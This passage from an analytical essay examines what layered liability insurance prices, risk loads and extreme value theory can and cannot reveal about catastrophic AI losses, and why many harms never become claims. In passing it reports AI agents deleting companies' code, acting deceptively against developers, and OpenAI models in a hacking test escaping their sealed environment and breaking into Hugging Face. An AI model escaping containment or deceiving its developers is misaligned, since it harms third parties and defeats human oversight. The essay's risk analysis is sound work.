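That 0.24% is close to the 0.26% the outsider would have found if the tail were heavy and the load were 1%. If the true load is instead 1% and the outsider removes 1.2%, the heavy tail leaves 0.055%, close to the light tail's true 0.041%. The light tail leaves a negative number. A mistake of 0.2% of the limit in either direction is therefore enough to make one of our two tails look like the other at the top of the tower.

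A mistake about expenses can do the same. If the outsider assumes that expenses take 30% of the $3.14m premium instead of 20%, they calculate a price after expenses of 1.10% rather than 1.26%. Subtracting the correct 1% load then leaves 0.10%, less than half the true loss on line. The same mistake would matter much less for the layer of $40m excess of $10m, where expected losses are four times the load.

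### The smallest risk that a price can reveal

How rare does a loss have to be before the price can't distinguish it from a loss ten times rarer? Suppose the outsider knows that the load is between 1% and 1.2%, and call the layer's loss on line p. The layer costs at least 1% + p. A layer with a tenth of the expected loss costs at most 1.2% + p/10. The first price is always higher than the second only if

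0.9p > 0.2%, so p > 0.22%.

Below 0.22%, or one total loss in 450 years, the same price could come from either risk. In general, this limit is about 1.1 times the width of the range in which the load might lie. The top layer is just above the limit, at 0.26%, if the exponent is 1, and far below it, at 0.041%, if the exponent is 1.5. If the load could be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, the limit rises to 1.1%, and only the two lowest excess layers are above it.

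Real loads can vary by much more than this. The loads on two similar catastrophe bonds, Mosaic and Atlas Re C, differed by more than five percentage points. With a range that wide, the limit would be about 6%, which is higher than the loss on line of any excess layer in the example.

A minimum rate on line distorts the estimate further. Insurance Insider's *Consensus emerges of new 2% minimum RoL* describes a 2% floor in property catastrophe reinsurance. If the example tower's insurers had the same floor, its top three layers would all have a rate on line of 2%. An outsider would then calculate an exponent of zero, which would mean that larger losses are no rarer than smaller ones.

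The closest thing to a public price for catastrophic AI cover has this problem. Trout considers a law that would require leading developers to insure against catastrophic harms, with no exclusions for the usual worst cases. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover for roughly 6% to 10% of the limit, and that cover much beyond $500m would probably be unavailable. For comparison, Trout puts typical prices at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology companies' professional liability.

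If prices of 6% to 10% of the limit covered only expected losses, they would imply a total loss every 10 to 17 years. But Kreps's stand-alone minimum was 6.9% of the limit even with no chance of a loss, so an insurer quoting 7% might expect a catastrophe within a couple of decades or practically never. The price does put a ceiling on the insurer's estimate, because an insurer that charges 7% and hopes to make money presumably doesn't think the loss on line is much above 7%.

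### Do comparisons work better?

An outsider who doesn't know the load may still be able to cancel it out by comparing prices from two years. Suppose the price of the example's top layer rises from 1.26% to 1.51% in a year, and the load stays the same. The loss on line must have risen by 0.25 percentage points, whatever the load is. The proportional increase in risk would still be unknown, because it depends on the load. With a load of 1%, the loss on line would have roughly doubled, from 0.26% to 0.51%. With a load of 0.5%, it would have risen by about a third, from 0.76% to 1.01%.

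The two policies also have to cover the same thing. In Robbin's example, the widget manufacturer's next policy costs $40,000 and covers $2.5m of a $10m layer that attaches at $15m instead of $5m. The rate on line has risen from 1% to 1.6%, even though the new layer attaches three times as high. Yet the premium for the whole layer has fallen by 23% as a share of the insured property's value, which looks like a price cut.

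Robbin uses one catastrophe model to estimate what the old and new layers should cost, then removes the difference between those estimates from the price change. Nobody has a comparable model for AI losses, so the outsider would do better to compare identical layers. Even then, the developer may have changed. If it has twice as many users as last year, it may have twice as many accidents even though its systems are just as safe.

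Loads change too. The 7.6% annual rise in excess liability prices that Lockton reported would add about 0.1 percentage points to the top layer's 1.26%. An outsider who attributed all of that to AI risk would conclude that the layer's expected loss had grown by more than a third. Some swings are much larger. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, recount that cyber insurers doubled and tripled many customers' premiums after an unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Customers could have faced such increases regardless of how careful they were.

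A control group would help separate out price swings that affect the whole market. If the price of a railway's layer at the same height rose by 0.2 percentage points in the year that the developer's rose by 0.25, only 0.05 points would be specific to the developer. But some of that could still be load, because insurers might have become more worried that an AI failure would hit many of their customers at once, and the railway's price wouldn't reflect that.

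Comparing two AI developers in the same month deals with that problem, because insurers' worries about AI in general should affect both. Suppose developer A pays 1.26% for the top layer and developer B pays 1.76% for an identical one. If both prices include a flat 1% load, B's loss on line is 0.76%, about three times A's 0.26%. If the load instead rises with the standard deviation of losses, and is still 1% for A, B's loss on line is only about 0.44%, or 1.7 times A's. B is riskier under both assumptions, but how much riskier depends on the load. The comparison works best if the same insurers are on both layers, since a different group might charge more for capital.

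### Would a price difference reflect safety?

Insurers might charge B more because its systems are more dangerous or because it is a bigger company. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect company size to be the main reason. Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, base their argument on the history of cyber insurance. Insurers send customers long questionnaires about their security, but a customer can truthfully say it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Since checking properly is expensive and takes expertise, most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry sector. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI systems will be even harder to assess, and that insurers competing for customers will avoid paying for proper checks.

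If they are right, we would learn little about safety by comparing developers' prices. Two developers with the same revenue would pay the same price even if one was much more careful, and the price gap between A and B might only reflect a difference in sales.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that AI is in some ways easier to study than earlier technologies. Insurers can cheaply "red-team" a working AI system (attack it on purpose to find its failures), which nobody would do to a working nuclear reactor. Trout also says that cyber insurers have begun to replace annual questionnaires with continuous scans of customers' systems. Even crude premiums rise with a company's size and the scale of its deployments, so they still reflect how much risk it takes on.

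Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, add that insurers' profits depend on pricing risk accurately, but acknowledge that sophisticated risk models for frontier AI don't exist yet. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is trying to build such models, so they have a commercial interest in the idea as well as relevant expertise. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a related case for compulsory insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), arguing that it would put insurers' own capital behind assessments of developers' safety.

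The two sides disagree more about what insurers could eventually do than about prices in the next few years. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price the technological risk of individual developers, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude prices may be enough to keep insurers solvent. If both points are right, early prices would be more useful for comparing AI developers as a group with other large companies than for comparing one developer with another. Red-teaming would probably improve the prices of low layers first. It can show how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but estimating the chance of a $300m loss from that rate requires many more assumptions.

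According to Trout, insurers had estimated by the 1970s that serious incidents at nuclear power plants would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. This suggests that insurers can sometimes judge the risks of a new technology well with very little data.

Heyes came to the opposite conclusion about much larger nuclear accidents in a 2002 article in Regulation. The article criticized the method that Dubin and Rothwell had developed and Heyes and Liston-Heyes had corrected. That method assumes that someone at the insurer knows the real odds and has priced them correctly. Heyes doubted that anyone there knew the odds and called the situation "symmetric ignorance", meaning that the insurer knows no more than the outsider. Heyes thought the true subsidy could be anywhere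 between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Trout and Heyes can both be right, because they are talking about different parts of the curve. If an incident is expected once in 400 reactor-years, a country with 100 reactors should have one about every four years, so a badly wrong estimate would soon be obvious. If there were five AI developers like the one in the example, one of them would have a loss above $300m only about once in 60 years, so underwriters could be wrong about the top layer for their whole careers without finding out.

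Underwriters who lack information may also copy each other's prices. In *Three layer problems and the GPD*, Fackler (2025) describes an actuary whose 12 past losses are enough to price a layer of $2m excess of $1m but not the layers above. For $5m excess of $5m, the actuary might use a market benchmark rate, which is common for motor liability in several countries. Verlaak, Hürlimann and Beirlant developed a way to derive such benchmarks from observed market rates without claims data. An outsider who worked backwards from a price set this way would mostly learn what other insurers had been charging.

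### What an outsider would need to see

The most useful disclosure would be the insurer's own estimate of the layer's expected loss, like the modeled figure in a catastrophe bond's offering documents. Without it, an outsider would need at least the following for each layer:

- The attachment point, limit and full premium, along with each insurer's share and any differences in what they charged.
- The policy wording, especially exclusions, aggregate limits and the treatment of defense costs.
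- Commission and other expenses, and any minimum rate on line that the insurers applied.
- The measures of size that the underwriters used, such as revenue or number of users, and whatever safety information they received.
- What the same insurers charged for layers at the same height in non-AI towers that month.

The last item would help most with estimating the load, but it is probably the hardest to get because it involves other customers' contracts. The safety information may not exist. According to CSIS, insurers often can't see which AI models their customers are running or whether the controls those customers claim to have are real.

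Regulators sometimes publish liability prices. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, single-reactor sites paid an average of about $1.1m in 2025 for $500m of liability cover. That is 0.22% on line for a policy that covers even small claims, and the premium has to cover expected losses, expenses and the risk load. The nuclear insurers' load must therefore be far below the 1% in our example, so an outsider can't assume that one industry's load applies to another.

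Even this price is easy to misread without the policy's terms. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the cover, describes the $500m as a single limit that covers the site's whole lifetime and does not renew each year. If a site had already used $71m of it, roughly what insurers paid for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the same premium would buy only $429m of cover, and the true rate on line would be 0.26%.

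## What do capped limits reveal about losses above the top of the tower?

If an outsider somehow got all of this information for the example tower, including the insurers' own estimate of each layer's expected loss, they could trace the insurers' exceedance curve accurately up to $500m. They still could not tell how far losses might exceed $500m, because no policy in the tower pays more once a loss passes that amount.

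### Why a $1tn loss costs insurers the same as a $500m loss

A layer pays its full limit on any loss that reaches its top, and the highest layer in the example ends at $500m. The insurers therefore pay $500m whether the loss is $500m or $1tn, and an underwriter calculating the average payment would get the same answer with either figure.

A layer's expected loss is the area under the exceedance curve between its attachment point and its top, so the curve beyond $500m, where the tower ends, doesn't affect any layer's expected loss. Two underwriters whose curves agree up to $500m will calculate the same expected loss for every layer, even if their curves differ widely beyond that point.

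On the example curve, S(x) = 1/x, the developer has a 0.2% chance each year of a loss that uses up the tower. Here are three ways the curve could continue:

- Losses stop at $500m. One year in 500 brings a loss of exactly $500m, and nothing worse ever happens.
- The curve continues as 1/x up to $1tn, so each tenfold increase in size makes a loss ten times rarer.
- Every loss that gets past $500m is a $1tn loss.

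The expected annual loss above the tower is the area under the curve beyond $500m. If no loss exceeds $500m, that area is zero. If the curve continues as 1/x up to $1tn, the area is ln(1,000,000/500) = 7.6, or $7.6m a year. If every loss above $500m is a $1tn loss, the expected loss above the tower is 0.2% of almost $1tn, or about $2bn a year.

| | Losses stop at $500m | Curve continues as 1/x | Every larger loss is $1tn |
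|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $1bn | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Expected annual loss in the five excess layers | $3.9m | $3.9m | $3.9m |
| Loss on line of the top layer | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| Expected annual loss above the tower | $0 | $7.6m | about $2bn |

The risk load doesn't help tell these cases apart. Every method underwriters use to set it starts from what the layer might have to pay, which is the same in every column, so the premiums are identical too.

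An insurer might break this rule if it considers its other losses in the same disaster. A $1tn AI catastrophe would probably hit its other policies and its investments too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that even insurers with no direct AI exposure would lose money on their investments if confidence in AI collapsed. An insurer might therefore charge more for a promise to pay $10m during such a crisis than for the same promise after an isolated accident. But an insurer that expected the crisis to bankrupt it might not care about the extra claim. Any effect on the price would be part of the risk load, where an outsider couldn't separate it from the ordinary cost of capital.

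Insurers' payments sometimes stop increasing well below the top of the tower. Trout expects AI policies to have per-claim limits far below their aggregate limits. If the example tower paid at most $100m on any one claim, its insurers would lose the same amount on a $100m claim as on a $1tn claim. Only a year with several claims could use up the other $400m.

### A ceiling on probability, but not on harm

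The prices put an upper limit on the probability insurers can assign to losses above the tower, but they give no information about the size of those losses. Loss on line is the curve's average height across a layer, and the curve never rises, so its height beyond $500m can't exceed the top layer's loss on line. In the example, the insurers can assign a yearly probability of at most 0.26%, or about one in 390, to a covered loss above $500m. The same ceiling applies to losses above $1bn or $1tn.

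The curve's actual height at $500m is 0.2%, so the ceiling is a little high. A thin layer of $10m excess of $490m would lower the ceiling to 0.202%.

An outsider who doesn't know the risk load can still use the top layer's price after expenses as a looser ceiling. If the insurers added a load of 1%, that ceiling would be 1.26%.

The 0.26% ceiling on the probability of a loss above $500m is only as good as the insurers' judgment, and it leaves out harms that would never produce a covered claim. The tower's prices are consistent with any probability between zero and that ceiling.

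Expected harm also depends on the size of the loss, which the prices don't limit. If the worst possible AI loss is $1tn, a 0.26% ceiling on the probability means that expected losses above the tower are at most about $2.6bn a year. If the worst is $20tn, roughly what *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives as US losses from the COVID-19 pandemic, the maximum is $51bn a year. Without a figure for the worst case, we can't calculate a maximum. For the failure of an AI model that many businesses share, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes the largest possible loss as "unbounded in the limit", because the number of customers is large and still growing.

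Statisticians call this situation partial identification. The data narrow the answer to a range, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't shrink the range to a single number. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, illustrate it with a US survey that tried to find out whether the 6,812 young adults in its sample had jobs in 1991. It got no answer from 18% of them. The employment rate could therefore be anywhere from 64%, if none of the nonrespondents had jobs, to 82%, if all of them did. Sampling error added only about one percentage point at each end, so surveying more people would barely have narrowed the range unless a larger share of them answered.

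In their analysis, the width of the range is the share of missing answers multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest possible values. For the AI developer, the missing answers are the sizes of the losses in the 0.2% of years when the tower runs out. That share is tiny compared with 18%, but the gap is far larger, because employment status can only be zero or one, while a loss could be anywhere from $500m to many trillions. With a worst case of $1tn, the range for the expected annual loss above the tower is 0.2% of nearly $1tn, or about $2bn wide, as the first and last columns of the table show. Ten more years of prices from a $500m tower wouldn't narrow that range.

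Horowitz and Manski conclude that, except in special cases, getting a single number requires assuming something about the missing data that the available data can't test. For losses beyond the record, people usually assume that the curve keeps the shape it had lower down.

### Extending the curve with extreme value theory

This assumption has some mathematics behind it. The central limit theorem explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve, whatever is being measured. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, does something similar for the largest values. For most well-known distributions, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as u rises:

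chance that a loss exceeds x, if it exceeds u ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. For a heavy tail, γ is 1 divided by the tail exponent. The example curve fits the formula exactly with a threshold of $100m, γ = 1 and σ = $100m. The right-hand side is then 100/x, with x in millions of dollars, so a loss above $100m has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding $1bn.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes how statisticians use the theorem. They choose a threshold, discard every loss below it, and find the values of γ and σ that best fit the remaining losses. They can then use the formula to estimate the size of losses much rarer than any in the data. Raising the threshold makes the formula more accurate, because it removes losses that don't behave like the tail, but it also leaves fewer losses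 to fit.

In the example, a loss above $100m has a 1% chance each year. The formula gives a one-in-a-million-year loss of $1tn if γ = 1, but $46bn if γ = 2/3, which corresponds to a lighter tail with exponent 1.5.

The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, but it doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. For example, the probability of a loss exceeding x could fall as 1/x up to $500m, stay flat until $1tn because no losses fall in between, and then fall again as a Pareto tail. The theorem would hold for this curve, but a fit to losses below $500m would miss the flat stretch and badly underestimate the chance of a loss above $1tn. As Engelke and colleagues acknowledge, there is no information where there are no data, so any statistical guarantee needs further assumptions. One of theirs is that the extreme cases come from the same distribution as the data.

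### How the error grows

Even when that assumption is right, the estimate gets worse as it moves further from the data. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) derives a confidence interval for the size of a rare loss under a heavy tail. The 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by F to the estimate multiplied by F, where

F = exp(1.96 × γ × ln(d) / √k).

In this formula, k is the number of losses above the threshold, and d is how many times rarer the target loss is than a loss at the threshold. The table uses a threshold of $100m and γ = 1.

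| Estimated loss | Yearly chance of exceeding it | F with 100 losses above $100m | F with 25 losses above $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| $10bn | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| $100bn | 1 in 100,000 | 3.9 | 15 |
| $1tn | 1 in a million | 6.1 | 37 |

With only 25 losses as data, the one-in-a-million-year loss could be anywhere from $27bn to $37tn. That interval is valid only if the Pareto formula is exactly right above the threshold and we know the full size of each loss. AI developers have had far fewer than 25 such losses. Two of them, the Tesla verdict and Anthropic's copyright settlement, have almost nothing in common.

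Someone working from prices would make even larger errors. In the previous section, an outsider who overlooked a risk load of 1% of the limit estimated a tail exponent of 0.35 instead of 1. If they extended that curve to $1tn, they would expect a $1tn loss about once in 1,300 years, compared with once in a million years on the insurers' own curve. A mistake about the insurers' cost of capital would have made such a loss look more than 700 times as likely.

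Banks once had to attempt an easier version of this. The international Basel II rules let them use their own models to estimate losses from fraud, errors and failed systems, but the models had to estimate the annual loss that a bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) calculates how much data this would take without assuming a formula for the largest losses. In its example, 1,000 recorded losses aren't enough to estimate even the size that one loss in 1,000 would exceed, because the uncertainty is bigger than the estimate. To estimate the annual figure within 10%, a bank would need about 100,000 years of losses. The abstract of a talk, *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, calls many of the problems insurmountable and suggests changing the rules instead.

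### When large losses grow out of small ones

Extrapolation makes the most sense when the same process causes both small and large events. In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) summarize this view by saying that catastrophes "started small and did not stop growing". An earthquake fits this description because its rupture begins at one point on a fault and can keep spreading.

Before 2011, Japan's official hazard map put the largest likely earthquake off the Tohoku coast at about magnitude 7.7. The earthquake that struck in March 2011 was magnitude 9.1 and killed nearly 20,000 people. Its seismic moment, a measure of how much the fault slips and over what area, was more than 100 times as large. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, show that extrapolation would have done better than the map. They fitted a curve to earthquakes recorded in the wider region from 1977 to 2010.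 The tail exponent was about 0.61, with an error of 0.04. The fit also showed that the curve starts to bend sharply downward only at magnitude 8.2 or higher.

But Kagan and Jackson couldn't determine from the earthquake record how much higher than 8.2 the bend might be, or whether there was one. They had to get the upper limit from geology. Scientists can measure how fast tectonic plates move, and earthquakes must account for much of that movement. When the tail exponent is below 1, most of the movement comes from the largest earthquakes, so the total can be used to estimate roughly how large they must get. This method put the bend between magnitudes 9.0 and 9.7 for all of the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides under another. The same methods predict about five magnitude 9 earthquakes per century, which matches the number that occurred. Kagan and Jackson were writing after the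 disaster, but papers published before it, including some of their own, had put the upper limit between 8.5 and 9.6.

AI losses have no equivalent of plate motion. Nobody can measure a total that AI disasters must eventually add up to, so a researcher who ran out of data would have no other basis for calculating the upper end of the curve.

Terrorism may be a closer comparison, because it depends on what people decide to do. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the September 11 attacks were, given the record of smaller ones. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the attack on New York, and fitted several curves to the attacks that killed at least ten people. They then calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the removed one in those 40 years. A Pareto-type curve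 gave about 30%, or 35% when they also estimated from the data where the tail started. Two other curves gave 19% and 11%.

This is good evidence that small events can be informative about a large one. Under all the curves, an attack of that size was not a freak event, and Clauset and Woodard suggest that the processes behind large attacks may not be fundamentally different from those behind small ones. But the estimates differ by a factor of three, and statistical tests couldn't determine which curve was right. The New York attack was less than six times as deadly as the next largest in the data, while a $1tn loss is 2,000 times the top of the example tower. The estimates would differ far more at that distance, because the two curves with lower estimates eventually fall faster than any Pareto tail.

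Clauset and Woodard's estimate also depended on how they grouped the attacks. International attacks, in which the attacker and target came from different countries, made up only 12% of the total but had a much heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.9 instead of 1.4. Using only these attacks, they estimated a 48% chance of an attack on that scale. When they fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon and combined the results, the estimate rose to 56%.

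### When large losses have a different cause

Engineers who design dams deal with a similar mixture, because some rivers flood for more than one reason. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) gives the rule that, if the causes are independent, the total rate of events above a given size is the sum of each cause's rate. A cause that accounts for almost none of the ordinary floods can therefore account for most of the extreme ones.

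*Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) compares a standard single flood frequency curve with a mixed one for the Pueblo Dam in Colorado. Both curves give the same size for the hundred-year flood. But the single curve's 500-year flood comes about once in 325 years on the mixed curve, and the single curve's thousand-year flood comes about once in 525 years. Checking the single curve only against floods up to the hundred-year size would not have revealed the problem.

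Sornette and Ouillon use the term "dragon-kings" for extreme events that come from a different mechanism than the rest. One of their examples is a simulation of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a surface. The blocks slip in groups of many sizes, and the smaller slips follow a Pareto-type curve. If the springs are stiff enough, though, all the blocks slip at once far more often than that curve predicts. AI deployments may be becoming more tightly linked in a similar way, since three companies' models account for more than 80% of them, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Sornette and Ouillon admit that dragon-kings are hard to identify with confidence, partly because there are so few extreme events to test.

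AI losses seem to come from several processes. The lawsuits so far have quite specific causes. Authors sued Anthropic over how it acquired books. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects wrongful death cases over AI systems to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, and each case involves harm to one person or family. A mass-casualty event might instead begin with a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen. Settling every copyright claim would not make such an attack less likely, nor would much better safeguards against biological weapons prevent any copyright claims. A curve fitted to losses from the lawsuits would therefore be a poor guide to losses from such an attack.

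The case for extrapolating is stronger for some other AI failures. A faulty update to a widely used model could disrupt ten businesses or ten thousand, and the size of the loss would depend mostly on how many relied on the model. Loss of control could also have smaller precursors. AI agents have already deleted companies' code and acted deceptively against their developers' wishes, and someone who sees these incidents as mild versions of a loss-of-control disaster has some reason to study their frequency and severity. Researchers already extrapolate within a single mechanism. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory to predict, from a limited set of test questions, how likely a model is to behave badly at least once in a million real ones. Its forecasts rely on the ten highest-scoring test questions, so they are sensitive to which questions the testers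 include. They also cover only how often a model misbehaves, so estimating losses in dollars would require a separate step.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds no loss history for AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly extreme losses cluster. It concludes that the only option is to estimate this from similar events, such as cloud outages. That may work for a faulty update, but a cloud outage has little in common with a pathogen outbreak.

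The curve may also be changing shape. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the worst individual losses seemed to grow. If small losses are becoming rarer and large ones more severe, the tail is getting heavier, and an exponent estimated from past losses would be too high. The data behind the 80% figure are noisy, and the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

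A single curve can fail badly. Suppose the example developer's lawsuits follow the lighter tail, with an exponent of 1.5, and there is also an unrelated one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1tn disaster. The disaster adds 0.01 percentage points to every layer's loss on line, so the top layer's rises from 0.041% to 0.051%. An outsider who knew the risk load only to within 0.2% of the limit could not detect that increase.

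Even if they knew every layer's expected loss exactly, they would underestimate the chance of a $1tn loss if they assumed a single Pareto tail. A tail fitted to the two $100m layers that attach at $100m and $200m would have an exponent of about 1.39 and imply a yearly chance of around one in 110 million, which is more than 10,000 times too low. The disaster's expected cost would be $100m a year, compared with about $2m for all the lawsuit losses above the primary policy.

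## Which AI harms would never reach the top layer as a claim?

The ceiling of 0.26% a year from the example tower's top layer applies only to covered claims above $500m. Harms of that size could be much more common, because a disaster costs the insurers nothing unless a court or settlement makes the developer pay, the policies cover the payment, and the insurers still have the money.

Let h be the yearly chance that the developer's systems cause more than $500m of harm. The chance of a claim that uses up the tower is then

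h × P(developer has to pay) × P(policies cover it) × P(insurers can pay),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the developer would have to pay for one in five of these harms, its policies would cover half of those payments, and the insurers would always be solvent. One harm in ten would then become a claim, so a ceiling of 0.26% on claims allows a 2.6% yearly chance of harm, or about one disaster every 38 years. An outsider who doesn't know the risk load, and has to use the looser ceiling of 1.26%, could only rule out harms with a yearly chance above 12.6%.

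The developer may also have to pay for only part of the harm. If it always pays a tenth, it takes a $5bn disaster to produce a $500m claim. With a tail exponent of 1, harms above $500m are ten times as common as harms above $5bn, so the ceiling again rises tenfold. With an exponent of 1.5, they are 32 times as common, and the ceiling rises to about 8%.

The 0.26% includes every kind of covered claim, and some of those have little to do with AI accidents, so the ceiling for accidents alone is lower. If copyright suits made up half of the 0.26%, accidents could account for at most 0.13%, and the 2.6% would fall to 1.3%.

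### Would anyone make the developer pay?

In the United States, someone injured by an AI system will often have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused their injury. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI's complexity can make the facts too unclear for a victim to prove negligence, even when it seems obvious that somebody made a mistake. Since the mid-twentieth century, courts have addressed a similar problem with defective products by reducing or removing the need to prove negligence, and the article describes strict liability as a viable path for AI too.

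It is harder to establish that a developer owed victims a duty of care when they suffer no physical harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, urges courts to extend developers' duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. If courts need to extend the duty, many such victims presumably can't recover much today. A developer whose model cost a thousand companies their sales without physical damage might therefore pay them very little.

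Contracts also keep some claims from reaching a developer's top layer. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A hospital that pays $2m a year for a model whose errors cost it $300m could therefore recover at most $2m from the developer. The hospital's patients never agreed to those terms and could still sue the developer, but Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* reports that early liability rulings have gone against the businesses using AI rather than the developers behind it. Those losses would fall on the hospital's insurance tower, and the price of the developer's top layer would not include them.

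A recent case shows how a harm can stay out of every tower. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the agents had done and $100m of computing power for community defenses, but by September OpenAI had not agreed. Even if OpenAI had paid the $100m and owned the example tower, the claim would have used up only the three lowest policies and stopped exactly where the next layer begins.

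Harms that cross borders are even harder to turn into claims. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American company's legal responsibility is unsettled. Tran also notes that private insurance has worked best where victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to measure. Some AI harms would have no such victims. If AI-written propaganda slowly made voters less able to tell what was true, the damage could be enormous, but no particular voter could prove a loss in court.

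### Would the policies cover it?

Verisk, the parent company of ISO, issued three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes their scope:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy.
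- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from product liability cover.

The product liability form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes any injury "arising out of" a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". A chatbot developer whose product liability policy had this exclusion would have almost nothing left to claim for.

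S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have all asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to remove the cover. But aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, but a filing only gives an insurer the option to use them. In July, Insurance Journal asked one of the people who wrote Verisk's forms how many insurers were using them, and he didn't know.

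CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many exclusions are to be expected, because each type of policy is meant to cover only a few risks. A company doesn't need its employment policy to cover a data breach if its cyber policy does. More worryingly, some of the risks aren't covered by any of the eight types.

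I doubt that a leading developer's own tower contains a blanket AI exclusion. The cover OpenAI reportedly bought was specifically for emerging AI risks, and a developer would have little reason to pay for a policy that excluded its main product. The new exclusion forms probably matter more to developers' customers, because courts may hold them responsible for an AI failure that their insurers no longer cover.

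A developer's tower is more likely to have narrower exclusions that could still remove many of the largest losses from coverage. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a government used an AI model to shut down another country's power grid, insurers could invoke both the war and infrastructure exclusions.

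ISO has also revised its war exclusion and written a new one for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the proposed date for both. Suppose a jury awards $600m against the developer, $400m of it punitive. If the tower has the new exclusion, the covered loss is only $200m, so the top layer, which attaches at $300m, pays nothing.

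Liability policies also normally exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. A developer doesn't intend a terrorist to use its model, so this exclusion shouldn't apply to most misuse. But if a developer released a model after its tests showed that the model would help terrorists, an insurer might argue that the developer expected the harm. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This exclusion would give them another reason not to investigate, and insurers would then have less information for setting prices.

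Insurers may soon have an exclusion for AI agents too. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting one. In the meantime, cover may depend on policy wording that wasn't written with AI in mind. After the Hugging Face break-in, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the term means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

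### When layers have different exclusions

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an article from a law firm, warns that policyholders may face competing exclusions within a single tower. Suppose that in the example tower only the layer of $100m excess of $100m excludes generative AI, and the developer's model causes a $450m loss. The three policies below that layer pay $100m in total. What happens above it depends on when the higher policies treat the lower ones as used up:

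- If the developer can fill the gap with its own money, the two upper layers still pay $100m and $150m. The insurers pay $350m and the developer pays $100m.
- If the underlying insurer must have actually paid, as in the Sierra Madre form, the two upper layers never start to pay. The insurers pay $100m and the developer owes $350m.

In the second case, the top layer's price would include nothing for generative AI losses, even though the layer's own wording covered them. An outsider would have to read every policy in the tower to discover this.

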